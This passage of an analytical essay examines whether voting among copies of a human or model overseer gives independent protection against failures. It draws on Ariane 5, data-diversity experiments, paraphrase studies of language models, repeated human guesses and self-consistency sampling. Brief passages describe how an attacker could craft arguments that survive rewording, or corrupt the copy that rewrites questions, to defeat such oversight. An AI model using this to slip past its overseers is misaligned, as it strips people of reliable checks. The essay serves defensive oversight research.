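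McAllister and colleagues point out that if one wrong answer is much more likely than the rest, voting works as though there were few possible answers. The bat-and-ball puzzle has many possible wrong answers, but people who get it wrong mostly say ten pence. If 40 per cent of people say five pence, 50 per cent say ten pence and the rest say something else, ten pence will win a large vote. If the 60 per cent who are wrong instead scatter among many answers, five pence will win. Manipulation is likely to concentrate errors on one answer, because an attacker presumably wants every overseer to make the same mistake.

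Eckhardt and Lee count a vote as failed whenever most of the voters fail, even if their wrong answers all differ. Such a disagreement is visible, and they acknowledge that a system could respond by handing control to a higher authority. But they assume that no such authority could adequately take over from software with a critical function. A tree of overseers might be able to wait while its panels send contested questions elsewhere. If so, the failures that matter most are those in which the majority agrees on one wrong answer.

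They also assume a perfect voter, one that never fails when comparing and counting the answers. This is reasonable when programs return numbers, but overseers return sentences, so someone has to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. If another call to the same overseer makes that decision, that call will also fail on some inputs. If those failures make one vote in 100 million come out wrong, they add ten failed votes per billion questions, which removes nearly all the benefit of independence in the first row of the table.

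### A question that comes up a thousand times

The calculations so far treat each question as a separate draw from a large supply. But a tree repeats many of its questions, which changes what a failure rate implies.

Suppose θ = 0.001 for some question, and the tree asks it 1,000 times. If θ describes one person's random failures, and each call is a separate occasion, the chance of at least one failure is

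1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Suppose instead that each person either always fails on the question or never does, and that one person in 1,000 always fails. We pick one person at random as the overseer and make 1,000 copies. The chance that any copy fails is 0.1 per cent, but if one fails, all 1,000 do. In both cases the expected number of failures is one.

Which is better depends on how the tree uses the answers. If a single wrong answer anywhere would ruin the result, a 63 per cent chance of at least one is far too high, and the deterministic overseer is much safer. If the tree can tolerate isolated mistakes, one wrong answer among 1,000 may do no harm, but 1,000 identical wrong answers are much more likely to ruin the result.

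If three voters answer the question each time and their failures are random, the chance that any of the 1,000 votes fails drops from 63 per cent to 0.3 per cent. With five voters it is about 0.001 per cent. The deterministic overseer's chance stays at 0.1 per cent with any number of copies. With three voters, the random overseer is therefore still more likely than the deterministic one to fail at least once, but if it does fail, it will nearly always fail only once. With five voters, the random overseer is better on both the chance of any failure and the number of failures.

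Repetition also affects the deterministic row of the table, where the expected number of failures is 1,000. If the billion questions are all different, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being in the overseer's failure set, the number of failures will nearly always be between 900 and 1,100. If the tree instead asks only a million different questions, each 1,000 times, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is a failure input and the system makes no mistakes. Each failure input produces 1,000 mistakes. With only 1,000 different questions, each asked a million times, there is a 99.9 per cent chance of no failures and a 0.1 per cent chance of a million or more.

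A tree that concentrates on fewer questions is more likely to avoid every failure input, but the results are worse if it doesn't. Fewer questions are also easier to check, since someone could examine 1,000 by hand before the system runs. These figures assume that common questions are as likely to be failure inputs as rare ones, which may be too pessimistic for sums and too optimistic for questions that invite a common mistake.

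Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive independently and that the mix of inputs doesn't change. In a tree, the answer to one question affects which questions come next, so inputs don't arrive independently. If the overall mix stays the same, the expected number of failed votes doesn't change, but the failures can arrive in clusters.

A change in the mix of questions, which Irving warned about, is more serious. If training leads the system to ask the hard questions in the table's third row a hundred times as often, the expected number of failed three-copy votes rises from 880 to 88,000, even though the overseers are no worse at any particular question.

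## Ariane 5 flight 501 and programs given altered inputs

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 flew for the first time. Two identical units ran the same navigation program so that one could take over if the other failed. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, both units failed for the same reason, and the rocket veered off course and exploded. θ(x) was 1 for the input they received, so the spare unit gave no protection.

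### The backup failed first

According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement, had the same hardware and software. One was active while the other ran alongside it on standby. If the main computer detected that the active unit had failed, it would switch to the standby at once.

The program converted a 64-bit floating-point number, called the horizontal bias, into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The horizontal bias depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. If the bias was too large, the conversion produced an error and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required.

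The standby unit shut down 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer couldn't switch to the standby, which had stopped during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data, and the main computer treated this as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that it began to break up.

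Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense after a random hardware failure, because the backup very likely still works. The board traced the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. On this flight, the rule switched off two units whose hardware was healthy, and it would have switched off any additional identical units too. The board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates, and that engineers assume software is faulty until they can show that it is correct.

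A tree of overseers could have a similar weakness if it dismisses any copy that behaves oddly and gives the question to a fresh one. If the question caused the odd behaviour, an identical replacement will behave the same way, and the tree may dismiss one copy after another without getting an answer.

### An old program on a new trajectory

The same program had worked on Ariane 4. Its engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three, the horizontal bias, couldn't exceed its limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

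The rocket didn't need the calculation that failed, which was meant to align the unit before lift-off. The calculation continued for about 40 seconds of flight because of a feature that let Ariane 4 resume an interrupted countdown quickly. Engineers had used that feature once, in 1989.

The program would therefore always have failed on this input, but no Ariane 4 flight had supplied it. Irving's warning about a changed mix of questions applies to overseers in the same way.

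Searchers recovered both units near the launch pad, and investigators read out their memories. The investigators also reproduced the failure by running the program on a computer with the flight's trajectory data. A random hardware fault would have been very unlikely to recur like this.

The board found that a ground test with simulated signals for the predicted flight would have exposed the problem before launch. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The engineers simulated complete flights many times with software models in place of the real units, so nobody had run the actual program on the inputs it would receive.

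### Trying again with a slightly different input

Each unit took its own measurements, and small differences in measurement or timing presumably explain why the two stopped 0.05 seconds apart. These differences couldn't save the rocket, because its velocity kept rising and soon exceeded the limit for both units. With other faults, a small difference in the input can prevent a failure.

Ammann and Knight (1986), in *Data Diversity*, proposed creating such differences on purpose by running a single program on several equivalent versions of the same input. They had noticed that programs often fail only in special cases, and that the same information can often be expressed in many ways. A sensor reading, for example, is accurate only to within some tolerance, so a program should work equally well with a slightly higher or lower value. If only the relative positions of some points matter, the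 system can shift or rotate all the points together.

Ammann and Knight call this step re-expression, and their paper, which forms an appendix to Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987), describes two ways to use it:

- In an N-copy system, N copies of the program run in parallel, each on a slightly different version of the data, and then vote.
- In a retry block, the program first runs on the original data, and an acceptance test checks the output. If the output fails the test, the system re-expresses the data and runs the program again. It continues until an output passes or time runs out, and in the latter case a backup takes over.

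Voting doesn't require anyone to recognise a correct output, but it alters the data even when the program would have succeeded on the original, which may introduce failures. A retry block alters the data only after a failure, but it depends on a good acceptance test, which can be hard to write.

### Large and small failure regions

A failure region is a part of the space of possible inputs where the program fails. Re-expression helps if it moves an input out of the region, so its success depends on the region's size and shape and on where in the region the input lies. If the region is long and thin, a small change can move an input out of it, provided the change goes across the region and not along it.

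Ammann and Knight tested the retry block on seven faults in programs that students had written for another experiment. Each input included a list of radar points, with coordinates between −40 and 40. To re-express an input, they moved every point to a random place on a circle around its original position. They tried circles with radii of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

For each fault, they took a set of inputs known to cause failure, re-expressed each one 50 times, and estimated the probability Q that the program would still fail. If the program originally fails with probability p, a retry block with n retries fails with probability

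p × (average of Qⁿ).

This assumes that the acceptance test is perfect. The table gives the percentage of each fault's failures that would remain.

| Fault | One retry, radius 0.001 | One retry, radius 0.01 | One retry, radius 0.1 | Three retries, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1, 6.3, 8.1 and 8.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7.1 | 92% | 59% | 26% | 3% |
| 9.1 | 99% | 90% | 39% | 7% |
| 6.2 | 100% | 98% | 87% | 75% |

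A single retry with the smallest change eliminated four of the faults, while fault 6.2 mostly survived three retries with the largest change. To see why, Ammann and Knight mapped slices of the failure regions for faults 6.2 and 6.3 by varying two coordinates and holding the rest fixed. They could map the slice for 6.2 with test points 0.2 units apart, but needed points a millionth of a unit apart for 6.3. The first slice had about 40 billion times the area of the second. In both slices, the program failed at every point they tested inside the boundary.

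An input's position in the failure region also affects whether retries help. If every input that triggered fault 6.2 had an 87 per cent chance of failing again on each retry, 0.87³, or 66 per cent, would still fail after three retries. In the experiment, 75 per cent did. The first retry tends to move inputs near the edge out of the region, so the remaining failures are mostly deep inside, where further retries are less likely to help.

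Ammann and Knight didn't test voting, but the formula from the previous section suggests how it would compare with using one altered input. If each altered input has an 87 per cent chance of failing, a majority of three will fail 95 per cent of the time, which is worse. If the chance is 26 per cent, the average for fault 7.1 at the largest radius, the majority will fail about 17 per cent of the time.

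### The same question in different words

The natural way to re-express a question for a human overseer is to reword it. If ten identical copies each receive a different wording picked at random, θ(x) becomes the proportion of wordings on which the overseer fails, so a majority vote helps if that proportion is below one half.

Christiano's overseer who fails on reading "not playing solitaire" has a small failure region in this sense. Most people rewording a message containing the phrase would probably change at least one of its three words. Rewording also lets every copy read the whole question, unlike splitting the message into separate words.

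Nobody has measured the failure regions of a human overseer in this way, but several researchers have done something similar with language models. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions, with no randomness in the models' word choice, so any change in an answer came from the change in the question. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that stayed too close to the original wording or changed its meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs of original and paraphrased questions agreed with the checks 92 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset.

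The results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, vary a lot between kinds of question. GSM8K has school maths problems, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and SimpleQA has short factual questions. For TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, "missed" includes questions that the model declined to answer.

| Test | Missed in the original wording | Missed questions that a majority of paraphrases got right | Missed questions that at least one paraphrase got right | Correct answers that the majority spoiled |
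|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.0% | 22.4% | 48.3% | 1.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 23.7% | 13.5% | 44.8% | 5.8% |
| SimpleQA | 61.7% | 7.2% | 20.4% | 11.3% |

Rewording a question often changes a wrong answer, but a vote among paraphrases helps much less than this might suggest, because it also makes some right answers wrong. On SimpleQA, the vote corrected about 46 of 1,040 answers and spoiled about 45. On GSM8K, it corrected about 13 of 970 and spoiled about 17. GPT-3.5, an older model, made more mistakes on GSM8K and benefited slightly, with about 66 answers corrected and 52 spoiled out of 929.

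A retry block with a perfect acceptance test would do much better. It would keep GPT-4.1's correct answers and could correct the answer to every missed question that some paraphrase got right, which is nearly half of the missed questions on GSM8K. But a system that could always recognise a correct answer would need a trustworthy overseer much less. Perfect tests are most plausible for questions like mathematical proofs, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

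Other experiments have found changes in both directions. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording the answer options in a multiple-choice science test corrected 102 of a small model's answers and made 149 right answers wrong. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of two other models by 6 to 10 percentage points. The published wording of a test question may be unusually favourable, perhaps because it resembles the model's training data, and this could explain the losses. Questions that arise inside a tree wouldn't usually start with such a favourable wording.

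In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) asked Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, several paraphrases of each question and took a vote among its answers. Across six tests, this raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over asking once. Asking repeatedly in the original wording, with random variation in the model's responses, raised it by about 0.9 points.

The benefit was smaller for stronger models. On a multilingual exam, voting over paraphrases raised Haiku's accuracy from 79.75 to 82.5 per cent, which removed about one error in seven. For Opus, the strongest model tested, accuracy rose from 88.25 to 88.5 per cent, a net gain of one correct answer in 400 questions.

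A bigger change to the wording isn't necessarily better. When Kozodoi and colleagues added typing errors to the questions, the answers disagreed on 37.8 per cent of questions, compared with 27.4 per cent for paraphrases, but accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. Larger displacements worked better in the radar experiment, where Ammann and Knight could treat the altered points as equivalent to the originals. A larger change to a question's wording is more likely to change its meaning.

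Reframing a question can change it more than paraphrasing does. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, asked one model yes-or-no questions in several framings and took a majority vote. On all three of their datasets, this vote was more accurate than one among different models given the same question. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports a similar result for checking proofs, a task closer to an overseer's. Twelve prompts, each representing a different way to check a proof, worked better together than the best single prompt repeated twelve times. Merging all twelve into one long prompt worked about as well as an ordinary prompt.

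### Errors that survive every paraphrase

If the meaning of a question causes the error, every faithful paraphrase will cause it too. A person who fell for the bat-and-ball puzzle would probably still say ten pence if it were reworded as "A ball and a bat come to £1.10, and the bat is a pound dearer". An overseer who has never learned a fact won't learn it from a new wording of the question. This may be why rewording corrected so few answers on SimpleQA, where no paraphrase produced a correct answer for about 80 per cent of the questions that GPT-4.1 missed.

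The same is true of a mistaken argument that persuades people through its reasoning rather than a particular phrase, because a faithful summary keeps the reasoning. In Ammann and Knight's terms, the failure region then contains every equivalent version of the input, so re-expressing the input can't move it out of the region. Ariane's failure was of this kind. Small changes to the velocity readings might have delayed the overflow for a moment, but no accurate reading would have prevented it.

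Some questions fall between these cases and the easy ones, with most wordings failing but a few succeeding. If an overseer fails on 90 per cent of a question's wordings, a majority vote across wordings will make failure more likely than asking once. Even with a perfect acceptance test, ten wordings picked at random would all fail 35 per cent of the time, and reducing that to below 10 per cent would take 22 wordings. In a tree with a billion questions, even five wordings of each would require five billion calls, plus the calls needed to write the wordings.

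Writing the paraphrases can create a new shared failure. A simple program can move radar points without understanding them, but whoever rewords a question has to read it first. If the text would turn its reader against the system, it could turn the copy who rewords it, and that copy could then write a harmful question for all the others. An honest copy could also misread an ambiguous question and put the same misreading into every version. Kozodoi and colleagues generated all the paraphrases of a question in a single call, which saves money but means one mistake could affect them all. They found that using a stronger model for this step didn't reliably improve the results.

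It can be hard to separate rewording a problem from solving it. "If a ball costs x pounds and a bat costs x + 1, and together they cost 1.10, what is x?" is equivalent to the original puzzle, and many people who answer ten pence to the original would get this version right. But anyone who wrote it that way has already done the step that the others get wrong.

An attacker who expects the system to reword questions can plan for it by using an argument that still works when summarised, rather than a trigger that depends on an exact phrase. Rewording therefore protects better against accidental failures and exact-phrase triggers than against a capable person trying to persuade the overseer.

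Even when the vote is wrong, the answers to different wordings may disagree, which gives a warning that identical copies given one wording can't. Knight, Ammann and Santos, in *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, proposed detecting errors by looking for unexpected differences between a program's outputs on equivalent inputs. Faghih and colleagues classed each response to these factual questions as correct, incorrect or declined. When GPT-4.1 missed a question in its original wording, different wordings produced more than one kind of response 54 per cent of the time in TruthfulQA and 42 per cent in SimpleQA. This method would not detect a mistaken belief that produces the same answer in every wording.

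## One person asked the same question twice

Asking a person the same question again on another day might correct a mistake that rewording the question doesn't. One person on two different days is a reasonable stand-in for two copies saved on those days. Psychologists have run many experiments in which they ask people the same question twice, mostly for numerical guesses. The less a person's answers vary between occasions, the less that copies in different states could correct one another.

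### Two guesses, three weeks apart

In 2008 the psychologists Vul and Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked everyone, without warning, for a second, different guess at each question. Some people guessed again immediately, and others three weeks later.

Averaging helps when two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. The United States had about 32 per cent of the world's airports, so someone who guesses 20 and then 40 averages 30, which is closer than either guess. Someone who guesses 10 and then 20 averages 15, which is no better than picking one guess at random.

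Vul and Pashler squared each error, so that large mistakes counted for more. Averaging the first guess with an immediate second guess reduced the error by about 8 per cent compared with the first guess alone, and averaging it with a delayed one reduced the error by about 18 per cent. They estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a delayed one about a third as much.

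In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 611 Belgian students after publishing their plan. Averaging the two guesses again reduced the error, but waiting made less difference than in the original experiment. Compared with the first guess alone, averaging reduced the error by about 8 per cent when the second guess was immediate and 10 per cent when it was delayed. The delay did increase the gain over the second guess alone, which it hadn't clearly done in the original, so Steegen and colleagues call the evidence on waiting mixed.

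Both experiments asked people for a second guess that was different from their first. Anyone who would have given the same number twice had to change it, so people probably vary less when they are free to repeat an answer.

### Assuming the first answer was wrong

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students in Basel to guess the dates of 40 historical events. They then asked about half of the students to estimate again without showing them their first answers. They told the rest to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and make a new estimate. The table shows the results of averaging each kind of second estimate with the first.

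| Source of the second estimate | The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date | Error removed by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, asked again | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Same person, told to assume the first was wrong | 13.6% | 4.1% |
| Another person | 17.6% | 7.1% |

Simply asking the students again brought almost no benefit. This is the closest match to asking two copies a question without special instructions, although the students' state had little time to change between answers. Telling students to assume they had made a mistake brought more than half the benefit of asking somebody else.

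A critique, *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, argues that the instruction's advantage disappears under measures of accuracy that don't depend on how often people give the same answer twice. It suggests that people may sometimes know they can't improve on their first answer, and change it only because someone tells them to. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* describes a continuing controversy over how to measure the benefit of averaging one person's guesses and how robust that benefit is. If the critique is right, people repeat many of their answers exactly without the instruction, so the votes of identical copies would vary even less.

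### The casino's champagne glass

The largest study of repeated guesses uses data from Holland Casino, a Dutch state-owned chain. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, it invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass. The closest guess won €100,000, and many people entered more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed all 1.2 million guesses.

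They asked how many different people's guesses must be averaged to match the accuracy of averaging many guesses by one person. Averaging five guesses by one person was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.44 to 1.66 people, depending on the year and the sample. For ten guesses, the equivalent was 1.63 to 1.96 people. By extrapolation, infinitely many guesses by one person would be equivalent to 1.59 to 2.06 people. Part of this gain came from players improving with practice. Without the practice effect, the range for infinitely many guesses falls to between 1.46 and 1.57, so asking two people once each would be more accurate than asking one person any number of times.

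The limit exists because a person repeats some errors. Van Dolder and van den Assem divide the error in a guess into three parts:

error = μ + u + v.

The first part, μ, is common to everyone. The second, u, belongs to one person and is the same every time that person guesses. The third, v, changes from one guess to the next. If u has variance τ² and v has variance σ², averaging endless guesses by one person removes v and leaves an expected squared error of μ² + τ². Averaging one guess from each of T people leaves

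μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T.

The two are equal when T = 1 + σ²/τ². If T is about 1.5, τ² is about twice σ², so lasting differences between people account for roughly two thirds of the variation in guesses, and changes within a person account for the other third.

Asking more people doesn't remove μ. In 2015 the geometric mean of the guesses was 86 per cent too high. The combined answer from all of that year's roughly 400,000 guesses was more accurate than only about half of the individual guesses.

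A person's guesses became less alike with more time between them. Guesses that a player entered together had a correlation of more than 0.8, which fell to about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. The part of the similarity that faded with time halved about every eight days. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that, even with unlimited time between guesses, endless guesses from one person would be worth as much as one guess each from between 1.75 and 1.99 people. The players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

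The game probably exaggerates how much one person's answers vary. A player could enter up to five guesses at once, and only the closest guess in the whole competition won, so it made sense to spread the guesses out. An overseer has no such reason to give different answers to the same question.

### Practice makes answers more alike

An overseer would presumably be better trained than a casino visitor, so the overseer's mistakes may be more repeatable. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within*, showed people displays of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. Each person saw six quantities ten times each, in a new arrangement every time. According to the curves Fiechter and Kornell fitted to the results, averaging many guesses by one person would remove about a third of the squared error.

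A second group first did twelve practice rounds and learned the right answer after each. The squared error of their first guesses was about a fifth of the first group's. But averaging one person's guesses no longer helped, because the guesses hardly varied. Averaging across different people still helped a great deal, and could remove nearly 90 per cent of the squared error according to the fitted curves.

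Practice removed most of the variation within each person and left each with their own bias. However, twelve rounds of counting asterisks is too little practice to make someone an expert, and the result may not apply to harder work. If training has the same effect on an overseer, it will reduce the number of failures and make a larger share of the remaining ones deterministic.

### From guesses to failures

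To connect these results with θ(x), we can count a guess as a failure if it is more than twice the true number. A player's θ is then the chance that their next guess will fail. A player who habitually guesses four times the true number has a θ close to 1, so asking again next week will rarely help. A player who usually guesses just under twice the true number has a θ a little below one half, so another guess could easily come out differently.

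A person's lasting errors, μ and u, therefore determine how far that person's usual guess is from the line, and v determines how often the next guess lands on the other side. Copies in different states can correct each other only when v is large enough to put some of their guesses across the line. If a person's usual answer is a failure, θ will normally be above one half, and a majority vote among the copies will fail more often than a single copy would.

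### Reading the same biopsy again

Professionals also change their minds about identical cases. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites results for pathologists who re-read breast biopsies they had diagnosed months earlier, which gave them time to forget the cases. They disagreed with their own earlier diagnoses on 8 per cent of invasive cancers, 16 per cent of cases of DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and 47 per cent of cases of benign tissue with some abnormal-looking cells.

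*Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) reports how often different pathologists disagree about skin lesions. Eight experienced pathologists independently classified 792 suspicious lesions, and all eight agreed on 53.5 per cent of them. The distribution of their votes implies that two of the eight, picked at random, would disagree on about 20 per cent of lesions. For melanomas that hadn't yet become invasive, two would disagree about 40 per cent of the time, and all eight agreed on only 10 of 73 cases.

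The tissues and diagnoses differ, so we can't use these figures to work out how much more pathologists disagree with each other than with themselves. *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* offers a more direct comparison. It found that readers of breast ultrasounds agreed with their own earlier assessments more than with one another's. The time between readings seems to matter here too. *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis* measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement between two readings of the same images was 0.77 when they were a month apart, 0.66 at two months and 0.56 at three.

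A self-disagreement rate shows how many errors a person repeats, provided that we also know how often the person is wrong. Suppose a doctor has to say whether a lesion is cancer, is wrong on 15 per cent of readings, and gives a different answer the second time on 10 per cent of cases. Whenever the two answers differ, exactly one is wrong. The doctor is therefore wrong both times on

15% − (10% / 2) = 10%

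of cases. Two thirds of the errors on the first reading recur on the second. If the doctor contradicted herself on 2 per cent of cases instead, she would be wrong both times on 14 per cent, and nearly all her errors would recur. In the notation used for pairs of overseers, the average of θ² is p − d/2, where d is the rate of self-disagreement. The formula requires a question with two possible answers and an error rate that stays the same.

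A high rate of self-disagreement therefore means that a doctor is less reliable, but also that asking the same doctor again is more useful. The biopsies that pathologists most often read differently the second time are hard ones, so a second reading can show that these cases, at least, are doubtful.

### Breakdowns too rare to appear

These studies measure common errors, mostly in numerical estimates. They don't measure one-in-a-million breakdowns, such as Christiano's example of an urge to watch the world burn, and nobody in them was trying to corrupt the participants with a clever argument. Many of an overseer's decisions also can't really be averaged the way numbers can. Averaging two bad guesses can produce a good one, but there is no similar way to combine a harmful plan and a useless plan into a good plan.

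The casino study is unusually large, but its 1.2 million guesses would contain only about one event that rare. Researchers also tend to discard the strangest answers. Fiechter and Kornell removed 34 of 7,500 guesses because they were at least ten times too high or too low, and so looked like typing mistakes. That was sensible for their purpose, but gross errors matter most here. If those 34 guesses were typing mistakes, they were probably random failures, since someone who types an extra zero once won't usually do it again.

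Extrapolating from ordinary errors to rare ones would require a strong assumption about how errors are distributed. Suppose that casino errors followed a bell curve exactly, even at the extremes, and that two thirds of the variation came from lasting differences between people. A player whose guess was higher than all but one in a million would then guess at least that high again about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0001 per cent if the guesses were independent. But the data can't confirm that the curve holds for errors that rare. The share of rare failures that recur could be anywhere from close to zero, if most are momentary lapses, to close to 100 per cent, if most are reactions to particular texts.

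The studies do support the weaker conclusion that two answers from one person aren't independent, even when weeks separate them. Anyone who claims that a person's rare failures are independent therefore needs separate evidence. The studies can't provide θ for a rare failure input, or the fraction of an overseer's rare failures that are shared between states.

### Rested copies and tired copies

Designers who use copies of a person, or a model that imitates one, could create this variation on purpose. They might save one copy after a good night's sleep and another after a long day, brief the copies differently, or have each read something different beforehand. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce rare failures.

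Tiredness may cause new mistakes, but it is unlikely to correct a false belief. Reading might correct one, as an explanation of the bat-and-ball puzzle does. Telling people to assume their first answer was wrong has helped in experiments, which gives some support for using different briefings. Herzog and Hertwig found similar gains when they asked people to predict a Swiss election first from their own point of view and then from that of someone unlike them.

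The drawback is that some states may be less reliable. In both versions of the three-week experiment, the second guesses were worse on average than the first, even though averaging the two helped. Herzog and Hertwig told 50 students to assume their first estimate was wrong. Averaging their two estimates made 36 of the students more accurate and 12 less accurate.

For example, suppose a rested copy fails on 1 per cent of questions, including 0.6 per cent on which every copy fails, whatever its state. The other failures are independent between states. A majority vote among three identical rested copies also fails on 1 per cent. If we replace two of them with copies in different tired states that each fail on 5 per cent of questions, the vote fails on about 0.8 per cent. If the tired copies each fail on 10 per cent, the vote fails on about 1.6 per cent, which is worse than one rested copy.

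An attacker might also benefit from the variety. A tired or suggestible copy may accept an argument that a rested one would reject, so using copies in many different states gives an attacker more chances to find one that will accept it. A panel vote can limit the damage if only one copy is persuaded, but not if that copy can pass the argument on to the others.

One way to limit these drawbacks would be to let the rested copy answer and use copies in other states only to flag disagreement. The system could then examine the disputed question more closely instead of counting votes. An unreliable copy would waste time with false alarms but couldn't outvote a good one.

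## One language model sampled many times

Designers who want copies of a trained model to differ must add the variation themselves, because the copies don't vary from day to day as people do. They usually leave some of the wording to chance. A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore start differently, follow different lines of reasoning and reach different answers.

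### Temperature

A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. If the model assigns a word probability p, then at temperature T the software draws it with a probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose the next word is "five" with probability 60 per cent, "ten" with 30 and "one" with 10. At temperature 1 these figures are unchanged. At 0.5 they become 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and at 2 they become 47, 33 and 19. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "five" approaches 100 per cent, so all the copies should give the same answer. However, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) notes that answers can vary even under settings that are supposed to be deterministic.

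θ(x) is now the probability, over these random draws, that the model fails on question x. A person may remember last week's answer, but separate runs of a model normally share nothing except the model and the question. Their failures on any one question should therefore be independent, as the voting formula requires. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this with five batches of 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. The success rate on a given problem varied between batches hardly more than chance would predict.

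### Three possible answers

Suppose a model gives answer A 45 per cent of the time, B 35 per cent and C 20 per cent. We sample it repeatedly and take the most common answer, breaking ties at random. The table shows how often the vote is right if the correct answer is A and if it is B.

| Samples | Vote is right if A is correct | Vote is right if B is correct | At least one sample is right if B is correct |
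|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% | 73% |
| 101 | 87% | 13% | practically 100% |
| 1,001 | practically 100% | 0.02% | practically 100% |

With enough samples, the vote picks the answer the model is most likely to give. Voting therefore removes errors that are less likely than the right answer, but makes an error almost certain when a wrong answer is the most likely one. In the B column, nearly every large sample contains the right answer, but the vote picks a wrong one.

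Lowering the temperature can have the same effect as voting over many samples, with fewer calls. If the answer is a single word, one call at a temperature near zero gives the most likely word, which is also what a vote over unlimited samples would return. If the model reasons at length first, choosing the most likely word at each step may not lead to the most common final answer, so a vote can still change the result.

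### Where the vote levels off

In 2022 Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of vote for language models and called it self-consistency. Two years later, Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 solutions for each problem in a maths set. The share of problems with at least one right solution kept rising, while the accuracy of voting levelled off after several hundred samples.

Bay and Yearick prove that the accuracy of voting levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. They then reanalyse Brown and colleagues' data and a later set of answers to MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. All the models in the table are from Meta's Llama family.

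| Model and test | Samples per question | One sample is right | Vote is right | At least one sample is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

Voting among the smallest model's answers had almost stopped improving the results by 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on only 20 per cent of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where less than half of the samples were right, but the right answer was still the most common because the wrong answers were scattered.

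These models are old and small, but newer ones show the same pattern. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, collected at least 80 answers per question from 11 open models to estimate how a vote over unlimited answers would score. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 74.4 per cent with one answer and 90 per cent with an unlimited vote. The vote removes about three in five errors but always gets three problems wrong. Someone who could always recognise a right answer would score 91 per cent with only five samples.

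The gain was much smaller for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. An unlimited vote raised its score from 72 to 73.2 per cent, removing about one error in 23. The format may be part of the reason, because wrong answers can scatter widely on AIME, where answers are whole numbers below 1,000, while a multiple-choice question has only three wrong options. But GPT-OSS-20B gained eight percentage points on the same science questions, so the gain also depends on the model.

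In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open models that reason at length before answering. On 150 competition problems, a vote among 16 samples was right 78.4 per cent of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7 per cent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in 43 per cent of cases, so even a perfect judge of the samples couldn't have found it in the other 57 per cent.

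They also tried asking the same model eight more times and replacing the original answer if enough of the new responses agreed on a different one. This rarely changed anything when they required five or six to agree, and never did when they required seven or eight.

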